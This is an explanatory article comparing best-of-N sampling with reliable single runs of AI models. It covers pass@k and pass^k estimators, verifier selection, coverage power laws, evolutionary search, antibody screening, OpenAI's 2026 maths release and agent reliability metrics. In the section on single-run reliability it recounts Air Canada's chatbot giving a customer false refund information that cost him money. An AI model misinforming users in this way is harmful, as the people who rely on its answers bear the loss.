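# Whether picking the best of many AI outputs can replace a reliable single output

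## What it means to sample many outputs, select one, and call a system reliable

In best-of-N sampling, an operator draws N outputs from an AI model for the same task and uses some check to choose which one to submit. It is common with language models on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) classes it as parallel scaling, in which a model produces several outputs side by side and the user receives one of them. The alternative is serial scaling, in which the model writes a single, much longer output. Both use extra computation after training, when the model answers.

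A model that succeeds at a task six times in ten will almost never fail ten times in a row. If a person or program can pick out a good attempt, the user gets a correct answer nearly every time, even though the model is far from dependable. Researchers and engineers disagree about the limits of this approach, particularly whether it can replace a model that gets the task right on every run. Definitions matter here because the same model can score well on one common measure of success and poorly on another.

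### Why the same request gives different outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Each token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so a different draw near the start can lead to a different method of proof or a different program.

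Language models often give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make the output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which engineers asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so a different order can slightly change a sum, and that can change which token ranks highest. When the engineers kept the order of the additions constant, all thousand texts were identical.

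Making a model repeatable does not make it correct. If the most probable answer is wrong, a perfectly repeatable model returns that answer every time, so best-of-N has no alternatives to choose from.

### Generate, check, submit

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure. The operator generates many candidates independently, at a temperature above zero. A candidate can be a short answer or a long piece of work. When Brown and colleagues had a model repair software, each candidate was the whole exchange between the model and its editing tools. A verifier then checks the candidates, and the operator submits one and discards the rest.

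The number of outputs sampled, N, varies enormously. AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, generated up to a million programs per problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that AlphaCode then filtered and clustered them by behaviour to leave a small set to submit.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses two rules that practitioners use to select an output. Under the first, the verifier scores every candidate and the system submits the one with the highest score. Under the second, the verifier only accepts or rejects candidates, and the system submits an accepted one at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system abstains, either submitting nothing or passing the task to a person. Iyengar counts abstention as a failure, but an operator for whom a wrong answer is worse than a missing one would count it differently.

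The term "verifier" covers several different ways of checking or choosing outputs. A proof checker, such as the one for the formal language Lean, mechanically checks whether a formal proof is valid. Tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A majority vote, as *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) defines it, outputs the most frequent final answer among the N candidates. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade the candidates. A reward model is trained to give outputs a quality score, which is used as a proxy for their true quality. A person can also read the candidates and choose. The proof checker comes closest to certainty, but only about the formal statement it checks. The majority vote uses no evidence beyond the candidates, so it is wrong whenever the most common answer is wrong.

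### Coverage, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one sampled candidate is correct, and Brown and colleagues treat it as equivalent to pass@k for programming tasks. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

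Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) handle customer requests for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. They associate pass@k with discovering solutions, and pass^k with the reliability and consistency that customer service needs. The two measures are equal when k = 1.

Take a task that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. All of them succeed with probability p^k. Averaging these expressions over tasks gives pass@k and pass^k. Nobody knows p exactly, however, and an evaluator has to estimate both measures from a finite number of runs. With n runs on a task, of which c succeed, the standard estimates for that task are:

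pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Suppose a model succeeds in six of ten runs on a task. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs fail in 4 of these choices, and all three succeed in 20. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%, and the estimate of pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%.

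The shortcut of replacing p with the measured rate c/n, instead of counting, biases the estimates of both pass@k and pass^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proved that the counting formula for pass@k is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments, and showed that the shortcut is consistently too low. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing runs from the pool and putting each one back, so one failed run can count several times. For pass^k the shortcut is too high, because one successful run can count several times. In the example above, it gives 21.6% for pass^3, while the counting formula gives 16.7%.

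Estimating pass^k by raising the success rate to the power k introduces an error that shrinks as the number of runs grows. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly in 70 of 100 runs. Cubing its success rate gives a pass^3, the chance that all three attempts succeed, of 34.3%, while the unbiased formula gives 33.9%. The same agent's pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is about 97%. A reader who saw only that figure would expect the agent to fail rarely, although it gets three in ten requests wrong.

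### Two agents with the same score

Pass@1 alone cannot predict the effect of repeated sampling. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has the same expected pass@1 as an agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@10 | 99.99% | 60% |
| pass^10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Selection can remove failures that come from chance, but it cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. Agent A has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4^10, or about 99.99%, and the probability that all ten succeed (pass^10) is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Agent B always solves six tasks in ten and always fails the other four, so both of its figures are 60%. Agent A is therefore much worse than agent B by pass^10 but better suited to best-of-N. It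 will almost always have a correct candidate among ten, while agent B will have none on four tasks in ten, however long the operator keeps sampling.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of agent test to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by pass@1. With three attempts, this ratio is 0.36 for agent A and 1, the highest possible value, for agent B. An agent can therefore get a perfect ratio while failing 40% of the tasks every time, so the ratio means little without pass@1.

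Real models fall between A and B because their success rate varies from task to task. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and showed three problems on which a single sample passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten samples raise the chance of at least one correct program to 84% on the second problem, but only to about 5% on the third. Across all 164 problems in their set, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them.

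Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorts problems by how often a model solves them in a single attempt. Problems solved more than 60% of the time are easy, and those solved between 10% and 60% of the time are reachable. Below 10%, a problem is "boundary" if 256 attempts give a better than 40% chance of at least one success, which requires a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt. The rest are out of reach. Zhou treats these cut-offs as conventions, but they show fairly well where sampling helps, since easy problems need little of it and it mostly wastes effort on those out of reach.

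Whether a problem is "out of reach" depends on the sampling budget. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every possible text some probability above zero would reach full coverage with unlimited samples, but real budgets are finite. When they gave competitive programming problems to the Pythia models, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, none produced a correct program, even with 10,000 samples per problem. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. This result cannot prove that the success rate is exactly zero, but the difference hardly matters to an operator.

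The best settings for sampling many outputs also differ from the best settings for a single run. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at temperature 0.2 and pass@100 at temperature 0.8. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one of the 100 programs has to be correct. Tuning that model for a large pool therefore makes each single run somewhat worse.

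### From a correct candidate to a correct submission

Pass@k assumes that whoever chooses among the candidates already knows which are correct. Chen and colleagues say so openly, reading it as the result of best-of-k with an oracle that has seen the tests. A working system has a verifier in place of the oracle, and Iyengar writes its success as a product of two factors:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

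The first factor is coverage, which rises with the number of samples. The second depends on the verifier and may change as the pool grows. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the success rate has an upper limit that more samples cannot raise.

Chen and colleagues' experiments give rough estimates of both factors. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. When it generated a hundred samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, which is its coverage. When the researchers picked one of the hundred without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5%. The selector therefore found a correct program in about 57% of the cases where one existed, and kept only about 7 of the roughly 40 percentage points that the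 extra 99 samples had added.

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, give an estimator for what the user of such a system experiences, namely the success rate of the one answer that the verifier picks. Sort the n stored candidates for a task from the highest verifier score to the lowest, number them from 0, and let α_i be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then, if no two scores are equal:

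best-of-k = Σ α_i × C(n − i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), with i running from 0 to n − k

The formula counts the draws of k candidates in which candidate i ranks above the other k − 1. If a verifier ranks four candidates and only the middle two are correct, pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%, but best-of-2 is 3/6, the same 50% that a single random candidate would score. When k = 1, there is only one candidate to select, so best-of-1 always equals pass@1.

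### Reliable enough for what

Authors use "reliability" in more than one sense. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses "capability" for success on a single attempt and "reliability" for consistent success across repeated attempts. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* pairs capability with pass@k and reliability with pass^k, and describes the gap between them as substantial. Per-instance reliability, the probability that one run does the task correctly and without damage, is simpler and better suited to comparing one run with a best-of-N system.

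A best-of-N system also submits one answer, and its user never sees the discarded candidates. The full process of generating, checking and submitting has its own success rate, so a low pass^k for the underlying model does not by itself show that the system is unreliable. If agent A generates ten candidates per task and a faultless verifier selects among them, about one submission in 10,000 is wrong. That system gets ten tasks in a row right 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for agent A alone. If the verifier picks at random, the system's success rate is only 60% per task. Agent B stays at 60% with either verifier. The comparison also assumes that the nine discarded attempts did no harm, which is plausible for programs in a test environment but much less so for changes to a real flight booking.

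A system should therefore be judged by whether the answer it submits is reliable enough for its use. A programmer who reads every suggestion before accepting it can accept a success rate that would be too low for an airline handling thousands of requests a day.

There are three competing views on whether selecting from many outputs can replace a reliable single run. The first is that many samples and a good check are enough. Brown and colleagues' results are the main support for this view where automatic checks exist. The second is that each single run has to be reliable, as critics of pass@k such as Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, argue. The third is that developers should use selection to improve the single run by training the model on the outputs that pass the check, as Hosseini and colleagues do. The three views disagree about how often the check errs, whether choosing from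 a larger pool makes the choice worse, whether attempts fail independently, whether anyone can check an attempt before it takes effect, and how much the extra samples cost.

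## The view that many samples and a good check can replace a reliable single output

Some tasks need only one success. A mathematician who has one proof gains little from a second, and failed attempts do little harm if nobody submits them. Supporters of repeated sampling argue that in such cases the failure rate of a single attempt matters only because it affects how many attempts are needed. Brown and colleagues write that "repeated sampling can amplify model capabilities during inference" when correct solutions can be identified. A small open-source project listed on Reservoir, a package index for the proof language Lean, makes a stronger claim. Its software re-checks every contribution with the core of Lean's proof checker, so "a careless or even adversarial agent cannot poison the library".

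Simple arithmetic supports this view. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p and the verifier makes no mistakes, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Reducing the probability that every attempt fails to δ takes about ln(1/δ)/p attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and 88 for a 99.99% chance. In this example, roughly tripling the number of attempts makes total failure about 500 times less likely, without making the model itself more reliable. A model with half the success rate needs about twice as many attempts.

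### The experiments in *Large Language Monkeys*

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling could achieve on five sets of tasks: grade-school maths word problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH), maths problems written in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), programming-contest problems (CodeContests) and real software faults reported on GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from each of two Llama-3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The software faults required longer inputs than these models could take, so they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct instead and limited it to 250 attempts per fault to save money.

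Coverage rose with the number of samples on all five tasks. The researchers then tried smaller and older models on MATH and CodeContests, and some of the weakest gained the most.

| Model and task | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

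With enough samples, the two Llama models and the DeepSeek model all outperformed a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time. The DeepSeek model repaired 56% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite this way, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system then available, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These percentages mean different things on different tasks. For the Lean and programming tasks, a proof checker or a set of tests determines whether a candidate is correct, and an operator could use the same check to choose what to submit. Coverage is then the success rate of the whole system, as far as the check can be trusted. GSM8K and MATH have no such check. The researchers counted a problem as covered if any candidate reached the known final answer. When they used majority votes and reward models to choose among the candidates, these methods selected correct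 answers for far fewer problems than were covered.

A model might also reach a correct number by luck in 10,000 tries. To test this, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama model's solutions to GSM8K problems, all with the expected final answer, and judged the reasoning sound in 96. On the problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 of 15 solutions were sound. Three of the four unsound solutions were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. It was also the only GSM8K problem in the sample for which the larger Llama model never produced the official answer. The high coverage on GSM8K therefore seems to come mostly from sound reasoning, though only 15 of the solutions checked were for the hardest problems.

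The strongest evidence that more samples can make up for a model's failures may be the shape of the coverage curves. Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples and found that models from the same family had similarly shaped curves, shifted sideways. Because a sideways shift on a logarithmic scale corresponds to multiplying the number of samples, a weaker model matched the coverage of a stronger one in its family when it had some roughly constant multiple of the samples.

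### Why coverage follows a power law

A simple formula often describes how coverage grows. If c is the coverage and k is the number of samples per problem, Brown and colleagues' formula is:

log(c) ≈ a × k^b

They fit the constants a and b to each model and task. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. When c is close to 1, −log(c) is almost the same as 1 − c, the share of problems still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of k, and each doubling of the samples removes the same fraction of what is left. The fit was good for most tasks and models but visibly poor for some, including the smaller Llama model on the Lean problems.

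Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this pattern is odd. On a single problem with success rate p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows, and so eventually much faster than any power law. Using Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, even though the average over the problems followed a power law.

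The explanation lies in how difficulty varies between problems. Let f(p) be the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all problems:

1 − c(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to zero unless p is very small, and for small p it is close to e^(−kp). Only the part of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) behaves there like C × p^(b − 1), where C and b are positive constants (this b is the earlier exponent with its sign reversed). Substituting u = kp gives:

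1 − c(k) ≈ ∫ C p^(b − 1) e^(−kp) dp = C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b − 1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). Roughly speaking, k attempts are enough for problems whose success rate is well above 1/k and too few for those well below it, so the unsolved share follows the share of problems with a success rate below about 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the average follows a power law, then under mild conditions the density of very hard problems must have this form near a success rate of zero.

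Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so ten attempts leave one problem in 11 unsolved and a hundred leave one in 101. If every problem instead had the average success rate of 50%, ten attempts would leave only one in 1,024.

On a single task with a success rate above zero, doubling the samples squares the probability of failure. The gain is much smaller on a mixed workload. With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many samples, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. More samples do keep helping, as supporters of this view say, but on a varied set of tasks the last few percentage points can take more samples than all the others combined.

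Schaeffer and colleagues also used the result to forecast coverage at any number of samples. They fitted a distribution to the success rates on individual problems and calculated coverage from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimate had about a tenth of the relative error of a curve fitted directly to coverage. For problems with no observed successes, the forecast depends on the shape they assume for the distribution near zero. If a model fails 1,000 times out of 1,000, its success rate could be one in 5,000 or zero. If some success rates are exactly zero, coverage will level off below 100%.

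### Programs, from AlphaCode to evolutionary search

AlphaCode, a 2022 contest-programming system, is the best-known early case of sampling and filtering on a very large scale. According to Brown and colleagues, its performance was still improving at a million programs per problem. AlphaCode also varied the descriptive tags in its prompts to make the programs more diverse than random sampling alone would.

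Brown and colleagues' figures for Gemma-2B show how few candidates may pass such a filter. On average, 0.02% of the model's programs passed the tests, or about two of the 10,000 generated for each problem. All the successes came from the 7.1% of problems that the model solved at least once, where roughly 30 programs in 10,000 passed. A contestant with an automatic judge could therefore solve one problem in 14 using a model that would be worthless to a programmer who used it directly.

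AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the scores of earlier candidates to produce better ones. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), it keeps a population of programs and has language models propose changes to them. A scoring function rates the new programs, and the best become starting points for the next generation. The language models get no further training during this process. Brown and colleagues had kept their attempts completely separate, but named learning from previous attempts as a likely improvement.

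*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports AlphaEvolve's results in searching for ways to multiply matrices with fewer elementary multiplications. Across 54 matrix sizes, its programs matched the best known method in 38 cases, improved on it in 14, and did neither in two. One improvement multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. A mathematician can confirm such a method by working through the algebra, no matter how many programs failed during the search.

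Other developers soon built on the idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists AdaEvolve, CodeEvolve and EvoX, from February and March 2026, and *ExpEvolve* (2026), on reusing experience from earlier attempts, followed in October. The work on Zarankiewicz numbers used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The Zarankiewicz problem is to find the largest number of ones a matrix of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. It suits evolutionary search well because a program can count the ones in any proposed matrix and check for the pattern, and a single valid matrix with more ones than any before it proves a new bound.

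### Proteins, antibodies and other molecules

Drug researchers have long screened large numbers of molecules to find a few that work, and generative models now produce many of the candidates. The verifier is a laboratory test of binding, which checks whether a molecule attaches to its target. Because such tests are slow and expensive, researchers usually filter the candidates by computer first.

*Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields* (2025) reports one such selection. The researchers used a model called FuncBind to redesign the H3 loop, a part of an antibody that strongly affects binding. They generated 10,000 different designs, grouped similar ones and chose 190 for laboratory testing, taking from each group the design the model had produced most often. On a rigid target site, 45% of the tested antibodies bound, compared with 2% on a flexible one, or 4% under a looser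 definition of binding.

If the tests were independent, a researcher would need to make about six antibodies at the 45% rate, or about 150 at the 2% rate, for a 95% chance of at least one binder. A laboratory that can test 190 could do either, so even the poor result fits the claim that more testing can make up for a low success rate. But the same method of generating and choosing antibodies gave very different yields on two sites, and a researcher facing a new target may not know in advance which yield to expect.

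Reported hit rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. ByteDance's *SeedProteo* (2025) reports that 70–80% of the protein binders tested in the laboratory worked on two therapeutic targets. In *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026), a "hit" in one set of 21,784 designs meant only a good enough score from a structure-prediction program. Of these designs, 32.6% were hits under one version of the score and 19.3% under a stricter version, so a computational hit rate means little without the rule for counting hits.

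A better laboratory check can also lower the hit rate. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of nucleic acid that bind to a target, and received laboratory results after each round. For the protein myoglobin, 20 of 196 candidates were hits in the first round and 9 of 244 in the second. The researchers attribute the fall to a counter-screen that removed molecules that stuck to the test material instead of to myoglobin. In the third round, after the agents had learned from those results, 184 of 549 candidates (33.5%) were hits. The researchers also tried replacing the laboratory rounds with 12 scores from nine prediction tools, and report that the laboratory rounds did better.

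Selecting antibodies for binding alone gives researchers a good starting point, but the other properties a drug needs require their own checks. *Probabilistic Steering of Generative Priors for Lab-in-the-Loop Antibody Optimization* (2026) describes newly designed antibodies as far from viable therapies, because few bind, those that do often bind weakly, and they rarely have these other properties.

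### The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one of those problems, the model produced a claimed result for about 9% of them. An airline could not use a booking agent with that success rate, but in research mathematics even a few dozen correct answers to long-standing questions would be remarkable.

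OpenAI selected among results for different problems, but probably did little selecting among attempts at the same problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. The October release is therefore weak evidence about whether picking the best of many attempts works on a single hard problem, but better evidence about whether an unreliable source of answers can be useful when its answers are checked and sorted afterwards.

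Most of the results had no machine-checked proof. Techno-Science puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%. The figures may differ because OpenAI kept adding formal proofs, or because the two sources count results differently.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. All three came from the unchecked group, which had no Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, making changes that ranged from repairing proofs to updating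 a citation.

Three withdrawals in a day are a poor estimate of the error rate, because many of the papers run to over 100 pages and experts may need years to work through them. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries most about the majority that have not been formalised. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof.

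Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. His suggestion is close to the selection rule that the view recommends, in which the operator submits only what the verifier accepts. OpenAI had come closer to that rule in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of ten results that each had a Lean proof. When it published the unchecked manuscripts as well in October, it left much of the checking to its readers.

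Even a Lean proof covers only the formal statement that Lean checked. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. A mathematician can rely on the formal proof if its statement is the right one, but has to check the written argument separately.

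OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, and Sutherland wants it to. Failed attempts do not make a checked proof less valid, but their number determines what each success cost, and knowing it would help other researchers judge how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

### The conditions for replacing a reliable single run

Brown and colleagues make their case for tasks where a verifier can find the few correct candidates among many wrong ones. With 10,000 candidates per problem, the check has to be automatic. It also has to be hard to fool, because every extra wrong candidate is another chance for a mistake to get through. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the same limit for systems like AlphaEvolve. When a reliable evaluator accepts a result, there are strong grounds for trusting it, but the approach works only in fields that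 have such evaluators, mainly algorithms, proofs and code.

Someone also has to build the check, which can take considerable work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. They usually began with a clear goal, such as packing as many unit spheres as possible around another one, but they spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and adjusting the task until the search led to valid solutions. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean so that more tasks can be checked automatically. The Lean proofs in OpenAI's release are an example, but the mismatch Hansen found shows that the translation needs checking too.

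Brown and colleagues also require that sampling raise coverage within a feasible budget, so the model must have a realistic chance of success on each attempt. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, an operator needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of at least one correct candidate. The operator is likely to run out of money first on the tail of very hard problems that produces the power law.

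Failed attempts must also do no harm. Brown and colleagues' experiments meet this condition by design, because a wrong proof fails to compile and a bad repair changes only a test copy of the software. An antibody that does not bind wastes some of the laboratory's money and time. In all these cases the operator can throw the failures away. The argument depends on that, so it does not apply to an agent that changes real flight bookings.

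## The view that each single run has to be reliable

A customer who asks an airline's AI agent to change a booking gets one run of that agent. If that run books the wrong date, it doesn't help her that nine other runs would have booked the right one. The same is true for a patient whose test results an AI system interprets and for a passenger in a self-driving car. An operator who sees thousands of runs can be reassured by a good average, even though each of these people gets only one run.

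*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. It told him he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused the refund because its policy ruled out refunds after travel. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages. The correct answers that the chatbot may have given other customers did not help this one.

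### Brooker's argument against pass@k

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, argued in January 2026 that pass@k hides this experience. Someone who tries an agent ten times and sees it work once, he writes, concludes that it is junk. One of his examples is a 20-sided die for which only one number counts as a success. A single roll succeeds 5% of the time, yet pass@100 is 99.4%. A large enough k makes any success rate above zero look good, which is why he calls the measure "exponentially forgiving".

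Brooker also points out that people give agents work with several steps and are satisfied only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability 95%, independently of the others, and the agent cannot recover from a failed step, a 20-step job succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Because small failure rates compound in this way, he considers pass^k a much better measure.

Brooker calls pass@k only "mostly" bunk because he makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. For these, repeated attempts improve the chance of success exponentially while the cost grows only linearly. He has defended a similar tradeoff in distributed systems, where many computers share a job. But he thinks such tasks are not common, and he wants anyone who reports pass@k to justify it each time.

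Brooker's exception is close to the conditions that Brown and colleagues set for repeated sampling, so the two sides agree more than the title of his post suggests. They mainly disagree about how many useful tasks meet those conditions, which Brooker doesn't estimate. His argument is also stronger against the measure than against best-of-N itself, because any single answer a user receives after a faultless check is correct.

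### From pass^k to a wider measure of reliability

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. After each conversation, the benchmark compares the final state of the database with a reference, which can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and others that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent that handles such a task properly in every run may get a pass^k of zero on it.

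Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure more than repeated success, so they looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability. From this they derived four dimensions of reliability, with twelve measures in total.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
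| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success with tool faults, altered data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate whether it has succeeded? | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance and severity of harm |

An agent is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is its ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

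The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If there are T tasks and p̂_t is the agent's observed success rate on task t, then:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Such inconsistency can be unfair as well as inconvenient. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves a refund request in three runs and refuses the same request in two, so customers with the same entitlement get different answers.

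The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that survived the audit. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was. They also had a language model judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

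Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Most coped well with failing tools, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

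Princeton's online tracker for this work covers the same 15 models. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the tracker has no scores for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. According to the tracker, the models added since January 2026 were all noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

### Problems with the consistency score

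The first published version of the outcome-consistency formula contained a mistake, which four outside readers reported. The formula divided the variance of an agent's results by the largest variance possible at its success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But the researchers had calculated the variance of the results with a correction meant for estimating a wider population's variance from a sample, which made it too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed outcomes, so the score came out negative and the software replaced it with zero. The early figures were therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome, and an agent got no more credit for four successes out of five than for three.

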